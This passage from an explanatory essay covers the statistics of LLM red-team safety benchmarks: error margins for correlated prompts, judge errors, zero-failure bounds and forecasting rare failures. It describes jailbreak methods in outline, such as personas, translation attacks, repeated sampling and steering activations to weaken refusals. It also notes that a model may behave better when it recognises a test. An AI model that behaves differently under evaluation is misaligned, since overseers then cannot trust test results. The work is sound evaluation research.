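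For *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025), researchers clustered prompts from several safety benchmarks and obtained six groups. They checked the separation with a silhouette score. For each prompt, this compares *a*, the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster, with *b*, the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

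The score runs from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.472, which means a typical prompt was about half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster. The paper calls this a clear separation, though the clusters could still overlap a good deal.

The groups' names raise more doubt. The researchers had a GPT-4 model label the clusters from an existing list of harms and told it to answer "Other" if nothing fitted, which it never did. Perhaps all six groups were on the list, or perhaps the model forced unfamiliar material into familiar categories. Someone has to read the prompts to find out which.

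Embeddings are useful for finding duplicates and gaps, whether or not the clusters are meaningful. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines HarmBench and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. It compares each safety set with an equally large sample of school maths problems, using similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99 because there is no accepted threshold for calling two prompts too similar. The safety sets contained far more near-duplicates than the maths problems. *SoSBench* (2025), a suite of 3,000 requests from six scientific fields, includes a map of embeddings that shows large regions covered by neither AdvBench nor another common collection.

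Both checks measure similarity of text. Two prompts can have almost identical embeddings and still get different responses, because a slight change of wording is sometimes enough to make an attack succeed.

### Grouping by which prompts fail together

A tester can also ignore the text and group prompts by their results. This requires running the suite on many models, recording which prompts each model fails on, and looking for prompts that tend to fail on the same models. One method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. In a standard version:

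chance of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's level of safety, *b* is the difficulty of the prompt, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. A model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 88% if *a* is 2 and 62% if *a* is 0.5.

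*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted models of this kind to responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. It also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why some results rise and fall together. The study excluded every prompt on which all the language models behaved alike, since such prompts couldn't distinguish between them. The method therefore can't place a prompt that every current model refuses, even if a later model fails on it.

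Groups of this kind may also change when a developer trains a new model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separately pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before a model learns to refuse.) They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They tested the resulting 150 small models on 3,212 attack prompts, with 20 responses to each.

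Failure rates on individual prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data. The models therefore shared much of the pattern, but a noticeable part of it was specific to the run. Some of the prompts came from HarmBench, where each combines one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates. Subtracting the average effects of template and request from the failure rates on these prompts increased the difference in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs on the same data from 0.210 to 0.525. This suggests that each run has its own weaknesses to particular pairings of template and request.

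Rankings of techniques were also unstable. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed. So in the version of the invented suite with one weak technique, a successor pretrained from scratch might have its gap under a different technique, even if the developer changed nothing else.

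It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models. The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The researchers' own labels for four of the models still showed a gap between shared and separate runs.

### When the groups miss the cause

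The main limit of grouping prompts by topic or wording is that the groups may not match what makes the model fail. If several groups exploit the same weakness, a suite that covers them all tests less than it appears to.

A 2024 experiment, *jailbreak steering generalization*, found signs in several older chat models that different jailbreak techniques work partly through a shared mechanism. The researchers compared each model's internal activity on disguised and undisguised versions of the same request, and calculated an average difference for each technique. The differences formed clusters, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style. But using the difference from one cluster to correct a model's activity also helped prevent attacks from other clusters. If the techniques do share a mechanism, a suite that uses ten of them contains fewer than ten independent tests.

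Grouping prompts by the model's internal activity might come closer to what causes its responses. *RACC* (2026) clusters a model's internal representations of a calibration set, a reference collection of safety prompts, and measures how many of the clusters a new suite reaches. The groups depend on which prompts are in the calibration set rather than on someone's list of topics. A suite could therefore reach every cluster and still miss a kind of attack that neither its builder nor the people who assembled the calibration set had thought of.

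## Calculating the margin of error when prompts are related

Prompts that exploit the same weakness tend to fail together, so the margin of error has to account for this correlation. It also has to be calculated for a specified population of attacks, because the same results can give a precise estimate for one population and a very imprecise estimate for another.

### What an attack success rate estimates

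Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that no one can observe directly. Three choices determine this quantity: the success criterion, which defines the unwanted behaviour; the distribution of requests, which describes what attackers ask for and how often; and the conditions of attack, such as how many attempts an attacker gets. In practice, the judge stands in for the criterion and the suite's requests stand in for the distribution.

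Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). One study they examined failed the validity requirement. It reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

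Another study compared success rates that were measured differently. Its new attack, which varied the model's settings, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new attack's result was selected from 392 responses to each request, while the established method produced only one.

To find out how much the extra attempts mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reused that study's 100 MaliciousInstruct requests. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate per response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts varied much more, rising with the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

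The effect of extra attempts depends on how the failures are spread across requests. If a model always fails on the same 20 of 100 requests and never on the rest, extra attempts change nothing, but if it has a 20% chance of failing on every request, 49 attempts will almost certainly produce a failure on all 100. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 somewhat closer to an even spread. Many requests became less likely to make it fail on a single attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of doing so.

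Simply repeating a request can work almost as often as a sophisticated attack. Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 undisguised requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

### The ordinary margin of error

The invented suite allows one attempt per prompt, so its 8% estimates the chance that a new prompt from the same source will produce a failure on the first answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for this kind of estimate. He supposes that the questions in a test are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. If the draws are independent, the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is:

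standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*) = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 1.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 8% plus or minus 2.4 points, or 5.6% to 10.4%.

The suite's 500 prompts are not independent draws, however, because each request appears ten times and each technique 50 times.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups, which Kaur applies to red-team suites:

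design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. If *ρ* is 0, one prompt's result doesn't help predict the other results in its family, and the design effect is 1. If *ρ* is 1, all the prompts in a family give the same result, so each family counts as a single observation.

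Even a weak correlation can widen the margin of error substantially when families are large. Suppose *ρ* is 0.1. If the prompts are grouped by request, *m* is 10 and the design effect is 1.9, so the 500 prompts give about as much precision as 263 independent ones and the margin grows to 3.3 points. If they are grouped by technique, *m* is 50 and the design effect is 5.9, so the effective sample size falls to about 85 and the margin grows to 5.8 points.

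A tester who has the results doesn't need to guess *ρ*. In the version of the suite with one failing technique, the ten techniques have failure rates of 80% for one and 0% for the other nine. The standard deviation of those ten rates is 25.3 points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 8 points, as large as the estimate itself. Independent prompts would give the same standard error with a sample of 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.08² = 11.5, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 11 or 12. (Miller's general formula for clustered standard errors gives 7.6 points, because it has no correction for a small number of families.)

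The choice of family changes the answer enormously:

| Pattern of failures | Unit treated as an independent draw | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 40 prompts | Prompt | 1.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| The same four requests under every technique | Request | 3.9 points | ±7.6 points |
| One technique, on 40 requests | Technique | 8.0 points | ±15.7 points |
| One technique, on 40 requests | Request | 0.6 points | ±1.1 points |

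The last two rows describe the same results. The suite applies the failing technique once to each of the 50 requests, so every request has a failure rate of either 10% or 0%, and the average hardly depends on which requests the builder picked. The correct margin is 1.1 points for a claim about new requests disguised by the same ten techniques, so the ordinary margin of 2.4 points is too wide. The ordinary margin is too narrow for a claim about new techniques drawn from the same source as the ten, where the correct margin is about 15.7 points.

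Adding requests would not make the claim about techniques more precise. The standard error would still be about 8 points with 1,000 requests instead of 50 if the suite had the same ten techniques. The builder would need about 435 techniques to bring it down to 1.2 points, if one in ten kept failing as badly as before. No calculation of this kind covers techniques from a different source, because the formulas apply only if new families resemble the old ones.

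These corrections also matter on real tests. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. The clustered error was about three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. A red-team suite that translates its requests has much the same structure as MGSM. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations from a table of results for individual items.

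### When a symmetric interval fails

The interval 8% plus or minus 15.7 points runs from −7.7% to 23.7%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many bad techniques happened to get into the suite. If one technique in ten is bad, about 35% of suites with ten techniques will contain none and about 26% will contain two or more. Possible scores therefore cluster at zero, with a tail of higher values, so a symmetric interval is only a rough guide.

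An exact binomial interval avoids impossible values. If one of ten techniques is bad, the interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. If every bad technique works on 80% of requests, the overall failure rate could be between 0.2% and 36%. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size such as 11.5 into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Ten techniques meet that condition if they are independent.

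Another approach is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. For the invented suite, the tester would:

1. Draw ten techniques at random from the suite's ten, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 50 results for each technique drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

For the version with one failing technique, the interval runs from 0% to 24%. Resampling single prompts instead of whole techniques would bring back the misleading margin of 2.4 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, follows the general rule of resampling the unit that matches the test's design. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but useful when the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

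Resampling whole families works well when there are at least a few dozen of them and one kind of grouping dominates. If a suite has just ten techniques, resampling can only redraw from those ten, so it never accounts for a technique worse than the worst one in the suite.

A model with random effects is better suited to a suite in which both the requests and the techniques are samples from larger populations. It adds up an overall level, a technique effect and a request effect, as in the simple analysis of a crossed design, but the sum gives the log-odds of failure instead of the failure rate. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of failure to the chance of no failure, and using it keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. The model treats the technique effects as draws from one bell curve and the request effects as draws from another, and estimates each curve's width.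 The tester can then simulate a new technique by drawing an effect from the technique curve. The model also works with families of unequal size. If only one grouping matters, a simpler option is the beta-binomial model Kaur suggests, which gives each family its own randomly drawn failure rate.

The margin of error is less reliable when it assumes that failure rates follow a bell curve. If nine techniques have a failure rate of 0% and one has a rate of 80%, the rates look nothing like a bell curve, and ten techniques are too few to work out the real shape. The tester should then publish the ten separate rates next to any interval, so that readers can see that one technique produced all the failures.

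### Rates per prompt and rates per response

Several answers to the same prompt form another kind of family. Kaur takes an example from the model card, or safety summary, that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and compared its responses with a fixed refusal. For four of the prompts, the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than the refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

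But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to real use, but Kaur points out that the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Responses to the same prompt were therefore correlated, and treating all 1,640 as independent would make the margin of error too narrow.

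Suppose that all five responses to each of the four prompts were harmful. The rate per response is then 20 / 1,640, or also 1.2%. Treating the responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, while treating only the prompts as independent gives 0.61. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Repeated answers still make an estimate more precise, up to a point. For *n* independent prompts with *K* answers each, Miller divides the uncertainty into two parts:

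variance of the estimate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / *K*) / *n*

Sampling more answers to each prompt reduces only the part of the variance (the square of the standard error) that comes from randomness in the model's replies. For example, if the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Any further reduction requires more prompts, and if prompts within a family are strongly related, the new ones need to come from new families.

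Miller advises against removing this randomness by lowering the temperature until the model always gives the same answer, because that changes the model's behaviour. A prompt that produces a failure 60% of the time might then produce one every time, and one that does so 40% of the time might never produce one. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance between prompts.

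### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Running two models on the same suite usually gives a more precise comparison than their separate margins suggest, because some prompts are hard for both. Suppose model A fails on 40 of the 500 prompts and model B fails on 25, including 20 that A also fails. Their failure rates differ by 3 percentage points. Combining the two models' separate standard errors gives a margin of about 3.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Calculating the difference prompt by prompt gives a margin of only about 1.9 points, which makes it much more likely that B is better.

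This calculation needs the same correction for families. If most of the 20 prompts on which only A failed use a single technique, the result may show only that B's developer has trained against that technique. Suites also need to be fairly large to detect small differences. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

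### Errors by the judge

None of these margins accounts for the judge's mistakes, which a larger suite won't reduce. One common mistake is to count a response as a successful attack when it complies but is useless to an attacker, like the back-translations in Nguyen and colleagues' test. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they repeated the attack, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

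They then had five people rate 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of attack on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. The researchers' own judge, which gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the response is, overrated them by only 0.01. HarmBench's judge did about equally well on this measure. The empty answers occur partly because attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

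Mistakes of this kind do the most damage when real failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = share of failures caught × true rate + share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model fails in 1% of responses, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. In 10,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 safe responses. The reported failure rate is 288 / 10,000, or about 2.9%, and over two thirds of the flags are false.

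As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain, an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example, the crossover comes at a true rate of about 17%. They recommend a correction from 1978 that turns the formula around:

corrected rate = (reported rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

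For the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. But the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from a hand-labelled sample. If the 2% comes from 200 safe responses, the uncertainty in that figure alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 hand-labelled safe responses.

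A judge that wrongly flags 2% is also better than the automated judges researchers commonly use, at least on difficult material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of responses. The best wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful responses in one set and 3.9% in the other. The second set left out refusals, which are usually easy to judge, so error rates may be lower in a suite where the model mostly refuses.

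A judge can have high overall accuracy even when many of its flags are false. In the set without refusals, 73 of the 330 responses were successful attacks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another published suite, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were not successful attacks.

The judge's errors may also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge flags the second model's responses more readily, whether or not they are failures. In real comparisons, the choice of judge can even change which model appears more vulnerable. In one study they cite, an attack worked less often on Claude Haiku than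 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge (24% against 40%), but more often according to a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

Correcting both models' rates with the same estimates of the judge's error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models using a weak judge that was more accurate on one model than the other. When the difference was large, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. In a test on real exam questions, the correction led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. He recommends labelling a separate sample for each model, at least until the tester has evidence that the judge's error rates are similar for both.

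When failures are rare, it is often easier for people to read every response the judge flags. In the example with 10,000 responses, that means reading 288 and discarding the 198 false alarms, which leaves a rate of 0.9%. The ten failures the judge missed are much harder to find because they are scattered among 9,712 unflagged responses. A random sample of 500 unflagged responses would contain, on average, about 0.5 missed failures.

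## Reading a result with no failures

The usual formula for the margin of error doesn't work when a suite produces no failures. With 500 prompts and an observed failure rate of 0%, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 500) = 0, which wrongly implies that 500 refusals prove the model never fails. To get a useful margin, the tester has to work out how high the true failure rate could be before seeing no failures would be surprising.

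### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the prompts in the target population. A prompt drawn at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model passes all 500 prompts in a suite, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 500.

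When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication. With ten patients, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

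The bound doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.6%, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating such beliefs openly and combining them with the data. For instance, a tester might treat experience with similar models as equivalent to 100 earlier prompts with two failures. Adding the 500 clean prompts gives an estimate of 2/600, or about 0.33%. The article also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can have the opposite effect when someone uses it in a further calculation.

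*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how pessimism builds up when people combine several bounds. If a suite has 24 clean requests in each of 11 categories of harm, the bound for each category is 11.7%, and so is the average of the 11 bounds. But if all 264 requests are independent, together they give a bound of 1.1%. A tester who reports bounds by category should therefore calculate the overall bound from the pooled results.

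### Ten techniques are only ten draws

The 500 prompts in the invented suite come from 50 requests and ten techniques. If no prompt produces a failure, the right *n* depends on what the tester wants to draw a conclusion about.

| Conclusion about | Clean draws | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, if all 500 were independent | 500 | 0.6% of prompts |
| New requests, under the same ten techniques | 50 | 5.8% of requests |
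| New techniques, on similar requests | 10 | 26% of techniques |

For a claim about new kinds of attack, the relevant bound is 26%. An attacker who invents a technique is in effect adding an eleventh to the suite, and the only evidence about it is the results for the other ten. The 50 prompts that share a technique establish fairly well whether that technique works, but together they are only one sample from the population of techniques. If 26% of all techniques worked on this model, about one in 20 random sets of ten would include none that worked. To lower the bound to 5%, the builder would need to test 59 techniques and find no failures.

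A technique that sometimes works can also fail on every tested request by chance. One that works on 2% of requests has a 36% chance of failing on all 50. The 26% is therefore best read as a bound on techniques that work on at least about 6% of requests.

This calculation assumes that the ten techniques are a random sample of all existing techniques, which they are not. Most are well known, so developers can train against them. Techniques missing from the suite may therefore be more likely to work, and the true share could be well above 26%. Choosing the ten strongest known attacks would instead make that figure too high, at least until someone found a stronger one.

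### How often an unsafe model passes

Kaur's July 2026 preprint applies the same arithmetic to published red-team suites. It comes from the research group of APIsec, a company that sells automated security testing. Kaur does not claim the mathematics is new and describes it as elementary, so readers can check the results by hand. Most of the failure rates in the calculations are assumed rather than measured.

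Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, that it fails at some worrying rate and that it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is under each:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^*n*

A ratio of 1 means that the clean result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means that it strongly favours the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the ratio is 0.07 if the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. A tester who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of the worrying rate at about 7% after a clean result. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same tester should lower that chance only from 50% to 44%.

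With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the worrying rate is 1% or 0.5%. If the worrying rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If it is above about 0.27%, a single failure counts slightly in the model's favour, because a model with the worrying rate would usually have failed more often.

Kaur uses the term false certification for a clean result from a model that does fail at some rate. Its probability is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the expression behind the rule of three:

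| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts passes a 520-prompt suite 59% of the time. The chance that a model which passed is unsafe also depends on how common such models are. If half of all models fail at this rate and the other half never fail, about 37% of the models that pass are unsafe. If only one in ten fails at this rate and the rest never fail, the figure is about 6%.

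The evidence needed from a clean result depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that existing suites are large enough for common kinds of harm and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger suites and rely on other evidence.

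### When the prompts are not independent

These calculations assume that prompts are approximately independent. Kaur acknowledges that real suites violate this assumption, and that any positive correlation within families makes a clean result more likely at the same failure rate. For example, suppose one technique in 80 works on a model, and it works on 80% of requests, so the overall failure rate is 1%. A suite of 500 independent prompts, each with its own randomly chosen technique, would miss the fault only 0.7% of the time. A suite combining each of ten techniques with each of 50 requests would miss it 88% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the ten techniques works.

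Even a milder correlation would weaken Kaur's more encouraging conclusion. If prompts are independent, 299 are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model that fails 1% of the time below 5%, and AdvBench has more than enough. But many of its prompts are near-duplicates. If they were in families of 25 with a within-family correlation of 0.1, the chance of such a model showing no failures would be about 8% under the beta-binomial model, instead of 0.5%. These values are illustrative, and determining whether AdvBench meets the 5% standard for a particular model requires estimating the correlation.

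Similarly, an expert red teamer who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial of a method, not 100. For a second independent trial, someone else has to start over without seeing the earlier attempts. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this framework in their own favour by counting every prompt as a trial.

### Positive controls

A clean result is informative only if the test would have found a fault. Kaur argues that a test should be judged by how well it distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones, not by its attack success rate. If a red-team campaign would flag 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.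 But if the campaign also flagged 90% of acceptable models, the ratio would be 1, and a clean result would not help distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur's numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real campaign.

To estimate the 90%, a tester needs positive controls, which are models known to have the fault. The tester can make them by training or instructing a model to misbehave, as Gupta and colleagues did when they checked Bloom on ten planted behaviours. The tester then runs the whole test on the controls, without adjusting it for them, and counts how many it catches. Running the same test on models believed to be sound gives the rate of false alarms.

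The number of controls limits what a clean result can establish. If a test detects the fault in all 20 of 20 controls, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 14%, so the tester can't justify a likelihood ratio much below 0.14 for a single clean run. More seriously, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could also pass where a control without this ability would fail. Detection rates from controls are therefore probably too high, and Kaur finds that developers rarely report them at all.

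### Forecasting failures from near misses

A suite that records only passes and failures treats all passes alike, even though one prompt might elicit harmful help once in 1,000 answers and another once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such differences to predict failures in much larger sets of queries. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's models.

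The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, *p*, of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
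4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of future queries. Read off the score and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the *n* queries.

In symbols, the fitted line is log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, and the forecast is *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

A straight line on this scale has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest probability by the same number. Suppose a line fitted to 1,000 test prompts gives 10^−6 as the highest probability to expect among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, so the forecasts continue as follows:

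| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% |

With one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts, the tester would almost certainly have seen no failures.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of draws approximately follows one of three standard curves. One of these, the Gumbel curve, has a tail that is straight when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel curve here, but the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts come true.

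The study tested whether a small set of prompts could be used to forecast the highest score in a larger set. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the actual highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. Their forecasting method fitted a line to the top ten scores, while the method they compared it with fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

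The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This advantage is important because a low forecast makes a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If that average covers the same forecasts as the factor-of-ten figure, the 28% outside that range missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so an individual forecast can be badly wrong.

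For forecasts about 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. With 100 prompts, the method did no better than the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure, because small probabilities add up across queries as they do across repeated attempts at one prompt.

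### What the forecasts assume

Most of these experiments measured harmful answers indirectly. For each question, the researchers picked one short harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes little compute because the probability comes from the model's word probabilities, without any sampling, but it leaves out the many other ways the model could word the same help.

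A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key term for the substance. The forecast for the worst query was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, 100 answers can't reveal a probability much below 1%, which leaves far less room for large errors. The cases that matter most are those where no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, and the forecast predicted 75% of them.

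The method also assumes that test prompts and later queries come from the same distribution. This held by design in the main experiments, because the same model wrote both under the same instructions. In real use, attackers adapt, and Jones and colleagues leave that complication to later research. Their forecasts therefore support a version of the same-kinds claim, extended to many more queries, but not the new-kinds claim.

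### Later work on rare failures

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the use of hand-written target sentences and instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open-weight models and collected 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but 74.0% produced at least one across the 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

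Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find at least one "failure" for 63% of requests that the model always answered safely. Olmo's figure is low, so false alarms were probably rarer than that, at least on its refusals.

Collecting 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, collect answers from the altered model, and give each harmful answer a weight:

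weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the original would give it once in a million, the answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Averaging these fractions over all answers, with safe answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. The estimates broadly matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

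Their results also show that testing one wording can reveal little about a request. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at disguise, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability went from about one in 10 million to 28%. In a check on 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, the original wording produced a harmful answer for 11% of requests and the worst rewrite for 61%.

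Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The random split put versions of nearly every request on both sides, so this was an easy test of generalisation. The predictions relied on the observed spread of probabilities instead of extending a line, so the result is not a replication of Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

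Importance sampling can also be applied to prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to maths problems generated from templates, where a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. The method identifies those inputs, samples them more often, and corrects for the extra sampling. A search for failures can then estimate how common they are, if the tester can calculate how much the search favoured each prompt. This calculation is feasible for a template with known blanks, but much harder for prompts written by people.

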